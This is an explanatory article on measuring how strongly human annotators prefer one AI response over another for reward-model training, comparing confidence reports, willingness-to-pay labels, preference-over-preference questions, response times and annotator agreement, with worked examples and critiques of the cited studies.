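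Suppose a lottery offers a 10% chance of $100, and an unsure, risk-neutral person treats it as worth $20 instead of $10. If offered $15 for certain, they may choose the lottery every time. Their confidence is low, but they consistently choose the worse option. A reward model that lowered β in response would predict choices closer to a coin toss. If it used the lottery's true value and β stayed above zero, it would still predict that they choose the $15 more often than the lottery.

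### Confident mistakes

Overconfidence that affects every report in the same way is fairly easy to correct, as with Ana. Shared mistakes are harder to correct because agreement between annotators can't reveal them. If a medical answer is fluent but contains a dangerous error, three laypeople may all pick it with certainty, which would make the wrong label look reliable.

Confidence may reveal little in such cases. Chang and colleagues used a language model to check whether each of 150 pairs of transcripts showed the intended difference in quality, and it rejected 36. The majority of annotators agreed with the intended ranking on only 39% of the rejected pairs, compared with 84% of the others. Average confidence was 1.49 in both groups, on a scale from 0 to 2. The agents may have ignored their instructions on the rejected pairs, so that the annotators were right to disagree, or the annotators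 may have made the same mistakes as each other, and their confidence doesn't help to tell which.

Paying people for accurate confidence reports can discourage exaggeration. Under one standard rule, a person states a probability r that their choice is right and earns 1 − (r − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if they are right and 0 if they are wrong. Someone with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.79 on average by reporting 0.70, but only 0.73 by reporting 0.95. The rule encourages people to report what they believe, but it can't correct a mistaken belief.

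The rule also needs an outcome to check, so the problem of deciding what counts as right returns. Paying people when they repeat their choices rewards them for remembering their answers. Paying them when they agree with the majority makes them predict other people's votes, much as Liu and colleagues' proposed instruction for graded labels does. Payment works better for questions with a correct answer, such as whether a reply contains an arithmetic error.

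The way a developer describes payment may affect how confident annotators say they are. *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* reports that the prospect of winning money raises people's confidence and the prospect of losing it lowers it, even when difficulty and performance are similar. *Neural and computational underpinnings of biased confidence in human reinforcement learning* describes the same pattern in people learning from rewards, who are more confident when seeking gains than when avoiding losses. If one group of annotators earned bonuses and another faced deductions, their stated confidence might differ even if their choices were equally noisy.

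### One person's choices or differences between people

Confidence is better evidence about which of a person's choices to trust than about which people to trust. De Martino and colleagues compared each participant's confident and less confident snack choices, and found that the confident ones were less noisy in almost everyone. Comparisons between people have given much weaker results. In the study by Brus and colleagues, people whose ratings varied more made less consistent choices (a correlation of −0.53), but rating variability had only a weak and statistically unreliable correlation with average confidence (−0.22). With 33 people, the true correlation with confidence could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.1, so a moderate link is still possible.

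People use confidence scales differently. In one of Chang and colleagues' panels, one pair of annotators were both certain about 16 of 75 comparisons, and another pair about 37 of the same 75. Setting a separate threshold for each labeller, as Stiennon and colleagues did, is a practical way to handle such differences. A developer who instead gave a higher β to everyone who often said "certain" would be mistaking a habit of using the scale for evidence of less noisy choices.

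People also differ in insight, meaning how well their confidence separates their good choices from their bad ones. De Martino and colleagues reproduced these differences in their model by adding noise only to the confidence report, which left the accuracy of choices unchanged. Two annotators with the same β can therefore differ in how useful their confidence reports are. The study excluded three people whose choices were too erratic to analyse and one who hardly varied their confidence, so insight probably varies more among ordinary annotators than among its 20 participants.

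A developer can allow for both differences by measuring confidence relative to each person's own average and estimating how strongly it predicts that person's reversals. If someone reverses 10% of their confident choices and 25% of their hesitant ones, the estimated 15-point difference would have a standard error of about five points even with 100 repeats of each kind. Few annotators will repeat that many comparisons, so the developer would have to combine each person's results with the group average, as with personal cut-points.

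## Are there better ways to measure how strong a preference is?

"Much better" and "fairly sure" mean different things to different people, and a developer has to guess what reward gap each phrase stands for. Researchers have tried four methods that don't rely on such words.

| Method | What the annotator does | What the answer measures | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | Names the most they would pay for the better response | The reward gap, in money | A slightly longer answer |
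| Comparing preferences | Says which of two preferences is stronger | The order of two reward gaps | A further question about two pairs |
| Response time | Only chooses | The reward gap mixed with the person's caution | Almost none |
| Agreement | Only chooses, as do several other people | How a group divides | Several annotators per pair |

### Asking what the better response is worth

Whitfill and Slocum argue that choices can't settle trade-offs between prompts, so they ask for payments. Their impossibility theorem has a short proof. Suppose one model does better on a medical question and another does better on a wedding message. Two developers agree on which response is better for each prompt, but one cares more about the medical question and the other about the wedding message. Their comparisons are identical, so any training method that relies only on comparisons would pick the same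 model for both, and one developer would get the wrong model.

The theorem covers only error-free comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't show that labels have to be numbers. If someone asked the two developers to choose between the two whole models, their plain choices would reveal the difference between them. Payments also supply the missing information, because a dollar is the same unit on both prompts.

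Whitfill and Slocum's labellers put the better response on top and entered the most they would be happy to spend to get it instead of the other one. The training loss is the squared difference between the model's reward gap and the payment:

loss = (gap − payment)²

Unlike a margin, this loss penalises a gap that is too large as well as one that is too small.

Five labellers provided more than 25,000 judgments on responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic preference dataset. They reported that naming an amount made each comparison take only roughly 6 to 10% longer than a plain choice, though Whitfill and Slocum call the figure anecdotal.

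The payments were hypothetical, though Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which real and hypothetical payments did not differ greatly. People could overstate every amount by the same factor without doing harm, but it would be a problem if they exaggerated more for improvements that sound important, such as safety fixes, than for better style. Some of the labels are not in money, because the researchers sometimes set the value of a reference improvement at 1 and asked people to value other improvements relative to it.

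Whitfill and Slocum suggest putting labellers on one scale by dividing each person's payments by their standard deviation. This works if everyone sees a similar mix of prompts. But suppose Ana judged only medical answers, and her payments varied by about $20, while Ben judged only wedding messages, and his varied by about 50 cents. The division would make improvements to the medical answers and the wedding messages look equally important, removing the difference that the payments were meant to capture.

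β could also be measured per dollar. If people chose a response worth $1 more to them 88% of the time, β would be 2 per dollar. The training data can't supply that estimate, because each pair has only one labeller, whose payment always favours the response they chose. A labeller who picks the wrong response also assigns the payment to that response. For a small separate set in which labellers judged the same pairs, Whitfill and Slocum report "congruence" of about 67% but don't define the term.

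### Do payments improve the model?

Whitfill and Slocum trained one language model on choices alone, using DPO, and another on payments, using a squared-error version of DPO. On held-out pairs, the mean squared error between the model's implied reward gaps and the payments was 55.92% lower for the payment-trained model than for the choice-trained one. They argue that the two errors would be similar if payments added only noise.

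That argument doesn't account for scale. Unlike training on choices, training on payments teaches a model how large its predictions should be. In an appendix, the researchers explain that they rescaled the payments to have the same standard deviation as the rewards from Bradley-Terry models. Matching the standard deviations isn't enough, and they don't report fitting the choice-trained model's rewards to the payments.

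Suppose payments have a standard deviation of 1, both models' predictions correlate with them at 0.3, and the payments and predictions all average zero. If the choice-trained model's predictions also have a standard deviation of 1, its mean squared error is 1.4. The payment-trained model can learn to make smaller predictions, with a standard deviation of 0.3, which lowers its error to 0.91. That is 35% less than the choice-trained model's error, although the payment-trained model is no better at telling large payments from small ones. If the choice-trained model's predictions had a standard deviation of 1.5, the reduction would be 61%.

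When the standard deviations match exactly and the correlation isn't negative, this effect can't exceed 50%. The reported figure therefore suggests that either the payments helped the model predict preference strength or the match was imperfect on held-out pairs. Multiplying the choice-trained model's gaps by the single number that works best on separate pairs would show which explanation is right.

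Whitfill and Slocum also present the payments as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. They say the model implies a logistic distribution of payments, whereas the real distribution has a sharper peak and thinner tails. But the model only assumes that the noise in comparing a given pair is logistic. The gaps can vary in any way from one pair to the next. If every pair in a dataset had a gap of 1, the gaps would form a single spike, and the choices could still follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. A relevant test would need repeated judgments of the same pair.

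A better argument for payments comes from an experiment with two models that differed on only three prompts. Labellers gave a choice and a payment for each prompt, then said which whole model they preferred. In 401 cases, training on payments favoured the preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on payments led to a model the labeller liked at least as much as the other 92% of the time, compared with 33% for training on choices.

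This tests the trade-off argument directly. But the same labellers supplied the payments and the final verdict, so some may have reached their verdict by adding up their own figures. Whitfill and Slocum also say they piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results, which may have exaggerated the difference.

The results from full training are less clear. A model trained on the real payments favoured the preferred response in 51.6% of held-out pairs, against 51.1% for DPO. With each pair weighted by its payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The payment-trained model did worse on differences of style, at 55.6% against 66.7%, which fits the aim of giving up small improvements for large ones. Its win rate on Arena-Hard was 5.9%, against 3.8%. None of these figures has an error bar, and they depend heavily on how strongly training holds the model to its starting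 point. When that constraint was weaker, the unweighted figures were 65.0% and 50.0%, and when it was stronger, both were 34.0%.

### Asking which preference is stronger

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose a question that needs no numbers: if A is better than B and C is better than D, which preference is stronger? The pairs can come from different prompts, so the answer contains information about trade-offs that ordinary comparisons lack. The question also involves no cut-points, so it doesn't matter that Ana says "much better" more freely than Ben.

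Enough answers of this kind would reveal the relative sizes of the gaps. For example, if a person prefers A to B exactly as strongly as they prefer B to C, B's reward is halfway between those of A and C. *ResponseRank* cites a 1955 result that, under reasonable assumptions, such comparisons can determine rewards up to a choice of zero and unit. However, people may take "stronger" to mean "surer", in which case their answers would rank pairs by β × gap instead of by the gap.

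Chittepu and colleagues use the weaker preference's gap as the margin for the stronger one:

loss = −log σ(stronger gap − weaker gap)

Suppose someone says they have a stronger preference between two medical replies than between two wedding drafts, but the model gives both pairs a gap of 1. The loss is 0.69, and training widens the medical gap. If that gap reaches 3, the loss falls to 0.13. At each step, training treats the wedding gap as a fixed number, because otherwise it could also reduce the loss by reversing the preference between the wedding drafts. The margin has to stay between 0 and 10 to keep training stable.

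No human answered these questions in the experiments. Chittepu and colleagues first derived the answers from UltraFeedback's AI-generated ratings, then asked the language model GPT-4.1-mini in a second experiment. They applied the loss to DPO and compared two ways of choosing the questions. One matched each preference with two weaker ones, so that all preferences were equally represented. The other paired preferences at random. These are the results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, with a larger reward model as the judge of the win rates:

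| Training method | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | |
| Margins taken from the ratings | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Compared preferences, equal representation | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Compared preferences, random pairing | 71.1% | 62.4% |

Equal representation gave the most accurate rankings, but random pairing gave the best responses. Chittepu and colleagues think equal representation makes the model fit many weak, noisy preferences and fit strong ones less well.

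Random pairing gives extra weight to strong preferences, much as the scaled loss does, which supports this explanation. Each preference appears in four questions on average, but training directly uses only the stronger preference in each question. A preference in the weakest tenth is the stronger one about 5% of the time, so training directly uses it 0.2 times on average, compared with 3.8 times for a preference in the strongest tenth.

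Random pairing had a win rate only 1.1 points higher than margins taken from the ratings, and each win rate is uncertain by about that much. With labels from GPT-4.1-mini on 5,000 preferences, the lead grew to 5.3 points, but RewardBench scores were almost the same for every method.

A test with noisy labels raises doubts about where the gains come from. Chittepu and colleagues randomly reversed the labels for which of two preferences was stronger, most often when the two were similar in strength. At the highest noise level, two preferences whose rating differences were four points apart kept the correct label only 56% of the time. Yet between the lowest and highest noise levels, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.3% with equal representation and from 67.2% to 69.5% with random pairing. The researchers conclude that the method is robust to annotator noise, but much of the benefit may not depend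 on knowing which preference is stronger. In a separate test where every label was equally likely to be reversed, win rates fell as noise increased, so the labels probably contribute something.

The time people would need to answer these questions is also unknown. The main experiment used 120,000 questions for about 60,000 preferences, and each question involves up to two prompts and four responses. Annotators who had just judged both pairs would have less to reread. A study with people could measure how long the questions take and whether the same person answers them the same way twice.

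### Why fast choices tend to be strong ones

A computer can record how long a choice takes without asking the annotator anything. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses these times in bandit problems, where a system repeatedly chooses what to ask in order to find the best option. It relies on a diffusion model of choice. As a person compares two options, evidence drifts towards the better one at a speed equal to the reward gap, with random fluctuations along the way. The person decides when the evidence reaches a barrier at distance a on either side of zero. The formulas are:

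P(first option) = σ(2a × gap)

average decision time = (a / gap) × tanh(a × gap)

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with β equal to 2a, so a more cautious person, who waits for more evidence, chooses more consistently but takes longer.

When the gap is large, the evidence reaches the barrier quickly. With a at 1, the average decision time is 1 unit when the gap is zero, 0.76 when it is 1 and 0.33 when it is 3. Doubling the gap from 3 to 6 halves the decision time but hardly affects the choices, because people already pick the better option 99.75% of the time. Decision times therefore add the most information when the gap is large and choices add the least. By the paper's formulas for large samples, a choice with its decision time is worth at least 34 choices without times at a gap of 3. The paper found that times add little when preferences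 are weak.

Under this model, response times can separate β from the gap, which graded labels couldn't do. For example, two people might each pick the first wedding draft 88% of the time, one with a β of 2 and a gap of 1, the other with a β of 1 and a gap of 2. The first would take 0.76 units of time on average and the second 0.19.

The separation works because the model assumes that everyone's evidence fluctuates randomly by the same amount. A third person could have a β of 2, a gap of 1, a barrier at 0.25 and half as much fluctuation. This person would also pick the first draft 88% of the time and take 0.19 units of time, just like the second. The times therefore determine the reward scale only relative to the size of the fluctuations, which nobody observes.

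The method is also harder to apply to chatbot answers. It subtracts a fixed time for taking in the question, but a long answer takes far longer to read than a short one. It averages the choices and times for each pair, but preference datasets rarely repeat a pair. In the paper's simulations on three real-world datasets, using response times significantly reduced errors in finding the best option.

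### Ranking one annotator's choices by speed

*ResponseRank* makes weaker assumptions. It sorts comparisons into groups, such as one annotator's answers, and ranks those in each group from fastest to slowest. This avoids comparing a slow reader's times with a fast reader's. It also uses only the order of the times, so an answer delayed by an hour-long lunch break counts the same as any other slowest answer.

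The reward model then has to reproduce the ranking. Suppose an annotator made one choice quickly and another slowly, and the model gives them gaps of 2 and 1. The method adds an artificial item with a gap of zero, which should come last. The chance that the fast choice comes first is e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰), or 67%. The chance that the slow choice then ranks above the artificial item is e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰), or 73%. The product is 49%, and the loss is its negative logarithm, 0.72. If the gaps were swapped, the loss would be 1.53. With only one comparison in a group, the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

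*ResponseRank* reports that this method needed only 61 to 83% of the data to match the Bradley-Terry model in simulations. Each simulation had 50 training comparisons in five groups with different typical speeds. When the times and choices came from a diffusion model, the most realistic of the three settings, accuracy with all the data rose only from 76.3% to 77.7%. In the other two settings it rose by about four points. The method needed the groups, because ranking all the comparisons together gave lower accuracy than ignoring the times.

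Grouping by annotator doesn't correct for changes in the same person over a day. In the diffusion model, someone with a barrier of 1 who compares two drafts with a gap of 1 picks the better one 88% of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. If they get tired and the barrier falls to 0.5, they pick the better draft only 73% of the time and take 0.23 units. The method would rank the tired choices as stronger preferences because they are faster, although the gap is the same and the choices are less reliable.

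Real annotation times gave poor results. The researchers trained reward models on MultiPref, grouping the comparisons by annotator and by the length of the text. They tested the models on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, and averaged each score over 30 runs:

| Signal used to rank comparisons | RewardBench 2 score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain Bradley-Terry loss) | 52.6% | ±1.0 |
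| Random order | 47.7% | ±1.7 |
| Response time | 47.2% | ±2.0 |
| Stated strength | 53.2% | ±1.2 |
| Agreement between annotators | 55.6% | ±0.9 |

Ranking by response time did no better than ranking at random, and both did worse than using no ranking. *ResponseRank* suggests that the cause is MultiPref's form, because the recorded time includes rating how strong the preference is, judging several other qualities and writing a justification. A form that separately recorded when the annotator chose would test response times more fairly.

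### Agreement as a measure of strength

Only agreement between annotators clearly improved on the plain loss, by 3.0 points. Stated strength (one annotator's label of "slight" or "clear") improved on it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

The test favours agreement over stated strength in two ways. Stated strength has only two grades, so it can rank at most two comparisons at a time, while agreement ranked 4.58 on average. A third of the comparisons also had no partner with a different grade. Agreement still beat the plain loss when the researchers limited its rankings to two comparisons, so longer rankings don't fully explain its advantage.

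The second difference is that the agreement score already includes stated strength. It averages the judgments of a pair's four annotators, counting a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, with opposite signs for the two responses. The experiment therefore compares one person's grade with four people's combined votes and grades, so it doesn't show that agreement is better than strength labels. A fairer test would average four people's grades in one version and count only their votes in the other.

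Agreement is also the most expensive of the four methods. *ResponseRank* reports that agreement matched the plain loss with about 30% fewer pairs, but each pair needed four annotators rather than one, so reaching the same score took 2.8 times as many annotations. A developer paying for new labels could spend the money on more pairs instead.

The score can also be the same for a group that shares a mild preference and a group that seriously disagrees. It is 0.5 if all four annotators slightly prefer the first response, and also if three clearly prefer the first and one clearly prefers the second.

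### When disagreement comes from different values

*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why people might split evenly between two responses. The prompt may have several good answers that appeal to different people, or the responses may be paraphrases of each other.

Their method turns agreement into a margin, which is 1 when all votes go the same way and 0 when they divide equally. A seven-to-three vote gives a margin of 0.4. Any even split gets a margin of 0, so the method can't distinguish a pair that people feel strongly but disagree about from one where the difference is trivial. The margin is reasonable for predicting how a population would vote, but it doesn't measure how much the outcome matters to anyone.

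To save money, Padmakumar and colleagues replaced human voters with ten answers from one language model. Differences between those answers come from randomness in how the model generates text, and may not resemble differences between people. They tested the resulting reward model on 150 examples, for which three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The correlation with these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on the 106 prompts with several good answers and stayed at 0.80 on the 44 prompts with one correct answer. They expected this pattern, but the sample is small and the paper gives no error bars.

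Agreement measures β × gap only if people share the same rewards and make independent errors. A seven-to-three vote could come from ten people who each have a 70% chance of choosing the first response, or from seven people who would always choose the first and three who would always choose the second. Asking the same people again would distinguish these cases.

When nobody votes twice on the same pair, votes on other pairs can help. If the three people in the minority preferred the shorter response, and the same three prefer shorter responses on other prompts, they probably have different values from the majority. If the minority consists of different people each time, with no pattern in what they prefer, noise is more likely.
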